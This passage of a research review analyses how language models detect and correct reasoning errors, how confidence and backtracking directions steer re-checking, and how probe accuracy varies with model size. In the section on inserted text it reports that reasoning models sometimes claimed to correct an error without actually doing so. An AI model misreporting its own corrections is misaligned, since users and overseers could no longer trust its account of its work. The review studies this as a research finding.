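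Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview tended to stick to their first answers, but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers compared with advice that agreed.

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. The results support the claim about detection better than the claim about repair. Another condition pointed out the mistake and its location by adding the text "Wait, I think Step *k* contains an error" after the wrong step, with *k* replaced by the step's number. Without the extra instruction, Qwen reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, Llama 35.2%, Mistral 13.3% and Phi-4 43.0%.

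Across all their usable attempts at these problems, the four models had solved 61%, 55%, 42% and 60% respectively. The comparison is rough, because the flawed solutions probably came more often from the harder problems, but it suggests that starting again may work better than repairing one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that poor detection alone explains why models fail to correct their errors. Claude detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected errors at a higher rate than DeepSeek, a stronger model.

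### How precise an error detector would have to be

Since the models' ratings are such poor detectors, Theron proposes that a separate program flag suspicious steps and insert the 10% tags. Whether this helps depends on the detector's precision π, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. For Llama without the instruction, a 10% tag gains 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points on a wrong step and loses 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points on a right one. The expected change per flag is

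10.2π − 13.0(1 − π),

which is positive when

π > 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56.0%.

This matches Theron's own threshold for Llama. More than half of the flags have to be correct, because a false alarm does more harm than a correct flag does good. The threshold varies a lot between models, as the table shows, and Phi-4's 20.5% is the least certain value because it comes from very few problems.

The calculation compares a 10% tag with a 95% tag. In practice, the alternative to a 10% tag would be to leave the model's own rating alone, and Llama's gain would then be 7.4 points. Theron didn't test correct steps with the model's own ratings, but if the loss stayed at 13.0 points, the threshold would rise to about 64%.

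In simulations by Tyen and colleagues, backtracking gained more on wrong answers than it lost on right ones for most tasks once a detector was 60% to 70% accurate. They measured accuracy as how often the detector gave the exact location of the first mistake, or correctly reported none, so this threshold isn't directly comparable to the previous one, though the figures look similar.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose one step in ten is a first error, and a developer uses ten-point falls in Llama's own rating as the detector. Among 1,000 steps, this detector would flag about 9 of the 100 errors (8.7%) and 37 of the 900 correct steps (4.1%). Only 19% of its flags would mark errors, far below 56%.

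The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with each correct step in a solution. Theron gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. If the error comes at the sixth step, the chance of reaching it without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

The precision a detector needs depends on how the model responds to a flag. If starting again gave Llama a 55% chance of success whatever the detector had flagged, its chance of success would rise by about 45 points after a wrong step and fall by about 27 after a right one. The precision threshold would then be 37%, but each restart would require another full attempt.

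### Reasoning models and inserted text

Theron's results come from mathematics and from models without training in long reasoning, so they may not carry over to reasoning models. Reasoning models react when someone alters their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), they expressed doubt more often immediately after an insertion and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. Expressions of doubt were slightly more common in solutions that later reached the right answer. Harmless insertions also raised doubt, though by less, so the models may be reacting partly to unfamiliar text rather than to the error.

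The timing of an error signal seems to matter too. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts that pointed to early errors, and reasoning models made a genuine correction in 67.1% of cases while still on their first solution. In later solutions to the same problem, they more often claimed to correct the error without doing so, or refused to correct it.

Visible backtracking is an imperfect measure of correction in these models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often reach the right final answer even when their written reasoning contains an inserted error. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of models that work with images and text before and after each hesitation, and found that hesitating did not consistently lower it. In one example, a model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out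 of 10.

The word "Wait" can also change the appearance of reasoning more than its content. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps. In the final version of one OLMo-3 model trained by reinforcement learning, "Wait," changed no more of the calculated values than "Next," did (−1.2 points, 95% interval −4.5 to 2.0), but AI judges labelled the continuation as a revision 15.3 points more often after "Wait,". A bare "Wait," may therefore harm correct reasoning less than a tag that gives the reasoning a 10% chance of being right, though no experiment has compared the two in the same model.

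## Steering backtracking and self-correction from inside the model

Reasoning models also write "Wait" and re-check their work when nobody has inserted a doubt. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) searched models' activations for what makes them re-check an answer or settle on it. They studied three open 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen3, and Distill, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model.

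### Repeated proposals of one answer

Cheng and colleagues define an answer proposal as a sentence in the reasoning that gives an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 12." Questions about an answer and guesses such as "Maybe it's 12" don't count. The researchers used a language model to identify the proposals, and about 89% of its choices agreed with their own labels.

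The questions came from five sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and each model answered each question four times. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer 6 to 10 times per trace on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed 52% to 62% of mid-trace proposals but fewer than 2% of final ones.

These figures leave out some real revision. A model may fix a mistake before it first proposes an answer, or drop an answer it offered only as a guess. Cheng and colleagues also discarded traces that reached the length limit without a final answer, which may well contain the most changes of mind.

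*First Try Matters* found a similar pattern in eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems. When a model produced another candidate answer, it repeated the previous one more than 90% of the time. The share of cases in which it replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

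A low share of corrections doesn't by itself show that checking fails. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 first answers right and checks every answer ten times. Even if it catches all five errors, only 5 of its 1,000 checks will be corrections. A better measure is how often the model corrects a wrong answer, which Cheng and colleagues also report.

### From stated confidence to backtracking

At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They didn't take a single digit as the rating. They averaged over the probabilities the model gave to all ten:

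c = Σ d · p(d), for d = 0 to 9

They split the proposals at the median rating and sampled 100 from each half. The confidence direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the end of the added words. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from activations at the proposals themselves, subtracting the mean for proposals in the middle of a trace from the mean for final ones.

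The ratings alone only weakly predicted whether the model would stop. Their rank correlation with stopping was 0.15, and the maximum possible was about 0.59 because few proposals are final. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

Steering had a much clearer effect. Cheng and colleagues took 500 new proposals, added a vector at the last token of each, and measured the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word. They also added the vectors at the end of the confidence question and measured the change in the rating. The table gives the difference between steering in opposite directions.

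| Vector built from | Backtracking, Olmo | Backtracking, Qwen | Backtracking, Distill | Rating, Olmo | Rating, Qwen | Rating, Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Final and earlier proposals | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a backtracking word | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although the two are almost at right angles (average cosine similarity of 0.03). The commitment direction had little effect on the rating. The match in backtracking is less impressive when compared with a third vector, a control that Cheng and colleagues derived directly from the probability of backtracking. The confidence direction achieved only 68% to 79% of that vector's effect.

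The reverse transfer probably failed because the commitment direction mainly selects the next word, so it can do little when that word has to be a digit. Cheng and colleagues converted each vector into the tokens it most favours or suppresses. For Olmo, the commitment direction suppressed words such as "However" and "Therefore" and favoured the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. Olmo's confidence direction ran from "questionable" and "uncertain" to "flawless" and "perfected", which could affect both a rating and a decision to re-check.

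Those words also suggest that the direction might represent a favourable or unfavourable tone in general. The study doesn't include a vector built from praise and criticism of something unrelated, which would be a useful comparison. It does rule out the possibility that the vector simply encoded position in the trace. High ratings tend to come late, but when Cheng and colleagues matched the two groups for position, the vector kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

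The backtracking test usually set α to 1, which adds a vector as long as a typical activation. This is a far bigger push than Kumaran used on Gemma 4. The test had no comparison with random vectors of the same length, but disruption alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because backtracking rose with a push in one direction and fell with a push in the opposite direction. The table also shows the best of each model's five vectors, which each came from a different set of questions. Olmo's weakest vector had a gap of only 0.24.

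It is less certain whether the models use this direction when nobody steers them. An activation's position along it then correlated with stopping at 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but at 0.00 in Distill. Cheng and colleagues also noticed traces in which the model gave up and settled on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem. They do not report whether high-rated proposals were more often right, so the direction may affect how readily a model stops without carrying much information about accuracy.

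### Effects on length, wording and accuracy

The next word alone is a poor proxy for the decision to stop, so Cheng and colleagues let the models continue from each proposal and steered every new token. The next table gives the changes in further proposals and length for mid-trace proposals, and the change in accuracy for all proposals.

| Model | α | Further proposals | Length (tokens) | Accuracy (points) |
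|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | +0.75 | −6.2 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | +0.25 | −2.0 | −618 | −0.6 |
| Distill | +0.5 | −4.4 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| Olmo | −0.25 | +6.0 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
| Qwen | −0.25 | +4.9 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| Distill | −0.1 | +3.3 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

Cheng and colleagues chose these strengths partly because they kept accuracy steady, so the small losses are partly a result of that choice. Qwen lost 13.6 points at α = +0.75, and its traces became longer instead of shorter. About half of the continuations also began at a final proposal, where the model was about to stop anyway and steering could do little to change the answer.

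The drawback is easier to see where an answer could still change. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals on problems where the same model had reached the right answer at some point in one of its traces, and right proposals on problems that it had got wrong elsewhere. The counts below are totals for the three models.

| Outcome | No steering | Towards confidence | Towards doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
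| Wrong proposal, right final answer (of 744) | 121 | 97 | 136 |
| Right proposal, wrong final answer (of 652) | 58 | 45 | 73 |

Without steering, the models corrected 16% of these wrong proposals. Steering toward confidence lowered that to 13%, but it also kept the models from abandoning some right answers. Steering toward doubt led them to correct 15 more wrong answers and to replace 15 more right answers with wrong ones. These differences are small, and many of the continuations start from the same proposal, so they could partly be noise. Still, they explain how a model can re-check much more often without its accuracy changing, since the extra checks do harm about as often as they help.

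In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come, so Cheng and colleagues also steered towards confidence from the first token, at α = 0.1. Traces became 8% to 20% shorter, while average accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Olmo, 0.4 for Qwen and 1.2 for Distill. Only Olmo's loss was clearly larger than chance would produce. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, but traces were only 3% to 10% shorter. This suggests that doubt is more useful early, when the model is still choosing an approach.

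Steering also changed how the models worded their proposals. In one example, Olmo proposes 107 as the answer to a competition problem and then considers whether the answer could be smaller. With added confidence, it instead writes "So I'll go with 107" and stops. With added doubt, Distill reopens a sum about lunch money that it had already solved correctly. Cheng and colleagues give examples of such changes but don't count them.

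They also tried changing the wording by adding a confident sentence after a proposal that the model would otherwise have questioned. The model then ended its reasoning within 128 tokens 16 to 44 percentage points more often than before. Steering at one token with α = 1 raised this rate by 10 to 26 points. A neutral sentence ("So the answer is…") had 39% to 67% of the effect of the confident ones. Much of the effect therefore came from restating the answer, regardless of tone.

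### What the amount of re-checking measures

Olmo made about 12 more proposals per trace at one of the chosen steering strengths than at the other, but its accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Someone who judged its competence by how often it checks its work would wrongly conclude that it was much more competent at one strength than at the other.

Models don't necessarily check their work less on easier problems. All three models got about 95% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right and 61% to 67% of GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions. Yet each proposed an answer more times per trace on the school problems than on the science questions (9.9 and 8.3 for Olmo, 7.7 and 4.7 for Qwen, 7.0 and 3.8 for Distill). The two sets differ in format (GSM8K asks for a number and GPQA Diamond for a letter), but *First Try Matters* found the same tendency within mathematics.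 *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes rechecks, which only verify an earlier result, from reflections that change the approach. Rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and their share was larger on simpler sets of problems.

Checking can still be useful. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking hurt accuracy on factual questions but helped on counterfactual arithmetic, where the usual rules don't apply. The models backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic, where forcing them to backtrack raised performance by up to 60%. The content of a check also matters. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, prompting for richer reflection fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had previously failed. Any fresh attempt would probably have fixed some of these, because the study selected cases that had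 already failed.

*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering a model to suppress reflection lowered accuracy by more than steering it to encourage reflection raised accuracy. This seems to conflict with the small accuracy losses in Cheng and colleagues' later work, but the earlier steering was meant to make a model stop reasoning early and give whatever answer it had reached. Steering after the model has proposed a complete answer leaves its main reasoning intact. *Unveiling the Latent Directions* also found that explicit instructions to reflect worked better than steering.

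Re-checking may help more in training data than in a finished model's answers. *First Try Matters* trained two smaller models on traces cut off at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, with the same total number of tokens. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer traces, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. This may be because repeated checks show several ways to solve the same problem.

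### Backtracking without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, describe a case in which backtracking went with higher accuracy. They studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons without writing anything. It passes its activations through the same four layers again and again:

hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 30

Here *R* is the repeated block of layers. The model's developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so its final layers can turn any intermediate state into an answer. Cui and Ye applied these final layers at every step to track the probability of each option on 260 four-option questions.

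A backtrack here means that one option led for at least three consecutive steps, then a different option led for at least three and was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, on a question about what starfish are, the model first favours "fish" and then moves to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

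Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked, which is probably a relative increase. The model moved to the right answer in 52% of backtracks, so a relative increase would put accuracy without backtracking at about 39% (0.52 / 1.34). If the difference were 34 percentage points, accuracy without backtracking would be 18%, which is worse than guessing.

This doesn't contradict the results on written reasoning, because the two studies count different events. Cui and Ye count only changes of answer, while most of the written backtracking in Cheng and colleagues' traces returns to the same answer. Cui and Ye's definition also makes a backtrack more likely to end on the right answer. The model seems to have abandoned only wrong options, since the three wrong options account for 100% of the backtracks. A random switch to one of the other three options would then be right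 a third of the time, which is still well below the observed 52%.

The comparison is also only a correlation. Questions with one tempting wrong answer may both prompt a switch and be easier to get right in the end. Cui and Ye didn't prevent the model from backtracking to see whether its accuracy fell, and they tested one small model on questions they had written themselves.

### Where a backtracking direction comes from

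Work on steering backtracking predates the work on confidence. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used steering vectors to increase and reduce backtracking on 50 new tasks in two models that DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning traces. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether that training creates the direction for backtracking or whether it already exists in the base model that the training starts from.

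Ward and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 of its traces. They ran both models over the same text and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. In each model, the steering vector was the mean of these activations minus the mean over all the traces at comparable positions.

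The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant and that training taught the reasoning model to respond to it by backtracking. This fits Tsui's explanation that reasoning models correct themselves more because of their training data.

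Researchers don't yet know what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it isn't merely a vector for those words. The base model was processing text written by a reasoning model, and may have detected signs that the writer was about to backtrack. The direction could therefore represent doubt in the text without involving any judgment about the model's own work.

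Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". They don't report whether the steered answers were better. Random noise also increased the use of "Wait", though much less than their steering vector did. In unsteered traces, the vector's direction was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack and sometimes inactive where it did, so they suspect it is one of several triggers for backtracking.

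This direction could plausibly represent low confidence, but no experiment has compared it with the confidence direction in the same model. Researchers could find both directions in a reasoning model and in its base model, then test whether steering the reasoning model with the base model's confidence direction also makes it re-check its work.

### Recovery from an off-topic push

A model may also have to recover from steering itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic at every token. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, many of which match a recognisable topic.

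In one example, Llama 3.3 70B is asked to explain probability while steering pushes it towards the topic of human body positions. It begins by describing how to stand and sit, then writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gives a mostly sensible explanation. The steering continues throughout, and the second attempt still contains a stray reference to a law of optics.

McKenzie and colleagues set the strength of each steering intervention so that first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 4,877 responses, 7.4% contained a restart and 3.8% ended with an attempt that scored higher than the first. That improvement occurred in less than 1% of responses from each of the four smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B). Without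 steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 responses.

These results aren't enough to show that recovery depends on model size. Only Llama 3.3 70B recovered at a notable rate, and it differs from the other models in training as well as in size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered it at an earlier layer, 41% of the way through the model, compared with 48% to 62% for the others. They chose that layer because it gave clearer results, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can correct the effect. Their measure also misses cases where a model drifts back to the topic without saying that it is starting over.

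### More attempts and better attempts

To see what drives the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with the wrong ones. They found 26 and set them to zero while Llama 3.3 70B was answering. As a control, they zeroed random features that were active about as often and as strongly. Separately, they added an instruction telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic.

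| Condition | Started again | Started again and improved | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic push only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The last column, which follows from the other two, hardly changes. The instruction made restarts more than four times as common, but a restart was no more likely to lead to a better answer. Removing the 26 features made restarts rarer, and the remaining restarts led to a better answer about as often as before.

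Three-quarters of the restarts still occurred with the 26 features removed, so these features are at most part of the cause. About half of the features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, and some were less active. On 20 new questions, removing only the features that respond to off-topic text reduced recoveries, but so did removing only the others. Each condition had about 240 responses and 7 to 12 recoveries, too few to show which group matters more.

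Fine-tuning had a similar effect to the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained it only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. As the proportion of these examples rose, the model started again more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. According to their project page, successful recoveries in this model rose from 0.4% of responses to 2.2% with the instruction and to 18.3% with fine-tuning.

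These gains are useful to someone who wants an answer, because a model that tries again more often at the same success rate improves more of its answers. However, neither the instruction nor the training gave the model a better way of getting an answer right. Trying again also carried little risk here, because the push had ruined most first attempts. In ordinary reasoning many first attempts are right, and Theron's experiments show that indiscriminate doubt can then do harm.

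The restarts also don't require a model to monitor its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the openings of its own off-topic answers and let it continue without steering. It started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering still on, it started again in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and steering makes it harder for the model to notice the problem and to recover from it.

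McKenzie and colleagues infer that only about half of the model's resistance to steering after a recovery comes from reading its own relevant text. They compared the text that followed 447 successful recoveries with new text that the model wrote, under the same steering, after an on-topic opening of similar length. The text after recoveries scored 54.5 on average and the new text 30.4, while steered answers with no such opening scored 8.7.

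How the recoveries were selected could explain much of the remaining difference. They were included because their last attempt scored better than their first, whereas the new text included every continuation. A group chosen for its high scores will usually beat one that wasn't, even if the same process produced both. A fairer test would restart the model just after the words of correction, sample new continuations under the same steering, and score all of them.

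## Why weak probes in small models may limit steering

A failed steering experiment is hard to interpret because a steering vector is only an estimate of the direction the model uses. If a probe often misclassifies new examples, its weights may point well away from that direction. Adding them would then move the activation mostly in irrelevant directions, so steering could have no effect even in a model that does have the property. Li and colleagues make this argument about Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest model, in which steering towards high capability reduced neither hedging nor self-correction. The same doubt applies to the 74% solvability probe, whose vector left accuracy unchanged.

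If weak probes are what limits steering, it should work better in models with more accurate probes.

### Probe accuracy and steering effects by model size

Li and colleagues compared five models on six properties, including self-assessed capability. In the table, the effect of steering is the change in a property's style score between α = −1 and α = +1. The mean uses the absolute values of these changes. A property counts as steerable if its score changed by at least 0.10 in either direction. The last two columns apply this threshold to the individual effects the paper lists.

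| Model | Probe accuracy, self-assessed capability | Mean effect, six properties | Steerable, as reported | Steerable, recounted | Changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.68 | 0.06 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | 0.18 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.31 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The mean effect grows with size in the Qwen family, as the argument predicts. But the reported counts and the smallest model's mean, which should be about 0.10, don't match the individual effects. More importantly, the number of properties that changed in the intended direction doesn't grow with size. If effects in the wrong direction count as negative, the averages from the smallest Qwen model to the largest are 0.10, −0.06, 0.02 and 0.06.

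Sample size could also explain part of the growth. The mid-sized models were tested on 16 questions and the smallest on 200. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if replies vary by similar amounts, the error would be about 3.5 times as large for the mid-sized models. Because the measure ignores the sign of the effect, this error looks like steerability. The mean effect in the two mid-sized models is less than twice the corrected figure for the smallest, so the increase could be noise.

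### How far the accuracies can be trusted

Li and colleagues describe a "phase transition" at around 10 billion parameters, above which all six properties become easy to decode. They tested only one model below that size, so they can't locate a threshold. Size is also hard to define, because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-14B uses. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total, but its probe was about as accurate as the smallest model's.

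The accuracies are also imprecise. With 80 test items per property, the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 for an accuracy of 0.68, and about 0.71 to 0.89 for an accuracy of 0.80. The difference between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B could therefore be due to chance.

The test set for the two largest models was probably much smaller. Every accuracy listed for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests seven test items. Llama 4 Scout's 0.71 would then be five correct answers out of seven, with a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. A perfect score on seven items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 0.59.

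These intervals also don't account for the choice of layer. The figure for each property comes from its best layer, apparently chosen on the same test items, which favours layers that did well by luck. In Qwen3-0.6B, the self-assessed capability probe averaged 0.63 over the ten layers listed in the paper. Some of the data for this model may contain a copying error. The listed accuracies for evaluation awareness and audience expertise match each other at all ten layers and never exceed 0.53, yet their best accuracies are 0.71 and 0.55.

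### What a given accuracy implies about the vector

An idealised case shows how poor a steering vector might be. Suppose the activations form two round clusters, each with standard deviation σ in each of *D* dimensions, whose true means are a distance δ apart. A researcher computes the vector by averaging *n* examples from each cluster and subtracting one average from the other.

Each average has an error with variance σ²/*n* in every dimension, and subtracting one from the other doubles it. Over *D* dimensions, the squared length of the error is therefore about 2σ²*D*/*n*. Almost all of this error is at right angles to the true direction, which gives the estimated vector a cosine similarity to the true direction of about

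cosine = δ / √(δ² + 2σ²D/n).

Along the estimated direction, the group means are only cosine × δ apart. A cut-off halfway between them classifies new examples with accuracy

accuracy = Φ(cosine × δ / 2σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. With a perfect estimate, the cosine would be 1 and the accuracy Φ(δ/2σ).

If we know the accuracy, we can solve these two equations for the cosine. Li and colleagues trained on 320 prompts, so *n* = 160. They don't report the length of the activation vectors, but the released versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B use 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions.

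| Model | D | Probe accuracy | δ/σ | Cosine with true direction | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.80 | 3.87 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

In the smaller model, a push of length 1 would move the activation 0.48 along the true direction and 0.88 at right angles to it. A larger α would restore the intended movement but increase the unintended movement in proportion. So the argument is sound in principle, since a probe with 68% accuracy can yield a vector mostly at right angles to the true direction, even when a linear probe with perfect weights would reach 84%.

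But it doesn't explain the difference between the two models. The larger model's probe is more accurate because its groups are further apart, but its vector is no better aligned because error accumulates across five times as many dimensions. Yet the larger model's score for self-assessed capability changed by 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the smaller model. The accuracies are also too uncertain to rank the two vectors. Over the 95% intervals, the cosine ranges from 0.33 to 0.59 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.36 to 0.51 for Qwen3-14B.

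Qwen3-30B's result is harder to explain with this argument. Its activations have 2,048 dimensions, and a perfect score on 80 test items implies a true accuracy of at least about 0.955. In the idealised case, its vector would therefore have a cosine of roughly 0.7 or more. That should make it the best aligned of the three vectors, but steering with it changed the score by 0.14 in the wrong direction.

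High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good vector either. If Qwen3-235B had seven test items, the same 80/20 split would leave about 28 for training, or 14 per group. With 4,096 dimensions, even a probe with a true accuracy of 0.95 would have a cosine of only 0.36 with the true direction.

### How well real vectors are estimated

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a difference of means and a trained probe can have different errors. Each question also appears with both prefixes, so subtracting the means would cancel most of the variation between questions, although that variation still makes individual prompts hard to classify. A difference of means could therefore be much better than the probe's accuracy suggests, but Li and colleagues steered with the probe weights.

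Measurements on another model, Llama 2 7B, suggest that the idealised case is too pessimistic for differences of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the paper by Braun and colleagues, compared vectors built from random subsets of a pool of 500 activation pairs with the vector built from the full pool. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

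The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates their agreement with the full vector. If the errors in different pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.95 with the full vector corresponds to about 0.93 with the true direction. For 160 examples to give a cosine of only 0.48, the squared error would have to be about 20 times larger relative to the signal. Each of the 500 pairs contained the same question with opposite answers, a much cleaner contrast than many researchers can arrange. The vectors also settled more slowly for behaviours that were harder to steer.

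Another result casts doubt on the idea that each behaviour has a single true direction. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour using seven kinds of prompt, which differed, for instance, in whether they included an instruction or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors performed about equally well on average. If two nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects, a low cosine similarity with one of them doesn't show that another vector will fail.

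### Correctness probes in models of different sizes

Li and colleagues' probes detect a prompt's prefix, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether small models represent their own chance of being right. Probes trained on models' knowledge or results are more relevant, and they don't improve steadily with model size.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, probed models on facts about football players, films, cities and songs. The probe read the activation just before the model gave the answer, for instance after "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled a fact "known" if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable than in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. This test is much looser than requiring a correct answer. The baseline in the table appears to be the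 accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

| Model | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 |

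In the 70-million-parameter model, the probe added nothing to the baseline. From 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, the gain over the baseline more than quadrupled, but the baseline itself fell, because larger models know more of the facts and the two labels become more equal in number. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the balance of the labels, hardly changed, so the larger gain isn't evidence of a clearer signal. The two Gemma models also had nearly equal AUROCs, both higher than that of any Pythia model, including one six times the size of the smaller Gemma.

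So a model may need a minimum size before such a signal appears, but Tamoyan and colleagues tested no models between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the range that includes Qwen3-0.6B. Size alone isn't enough, since an untrained copy of Pythia 1.4B was also at the baseline.

Probes that use only the question to predict whether a model will answer correctly show a similar pattern at larger sizes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on trivia and found an AUROC of 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.735 for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.826 for Llama 3.3 70B. The other three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranged from 0.734 to 0.796. The larger Llama has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its AUROC was only 0.022 higher. Training methods differ between these models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

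Model size may matter more for how many examples a probe needs. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes became useful with as few as 160 examples and did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of about 48,500, and that larger models needed fewer. A weak probe in a small model may therefore improve with more data. But more trivia questions didn't help the probe predict success on GSM8K's mathematics problems, because they were the wrong kind of question and only made the estimate of the same direction more precise.

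*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) did find that probes were consistently more accurate for larger models, across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but these probes had a different target. They read the prompt's last token and predicted what the model would eventually do, such as which option it would choose after writing an explanation. Accuracy may have improved with size because larger models settle on an answer earlier.

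When Ashok and May tried to predict whether a model's chosen option would be wrong, their accuracy was close to chance. Their questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses were labeled correct, which made the labels less reliable. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used open questions to avoid this problem, which may be one reason their probes worked better. The improvement with model size in Ashok and May's study was in predicting what a model will say, and doesn't show that larger models better anticipate their own errors.

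### Well-estimated vectors that steer unreliably

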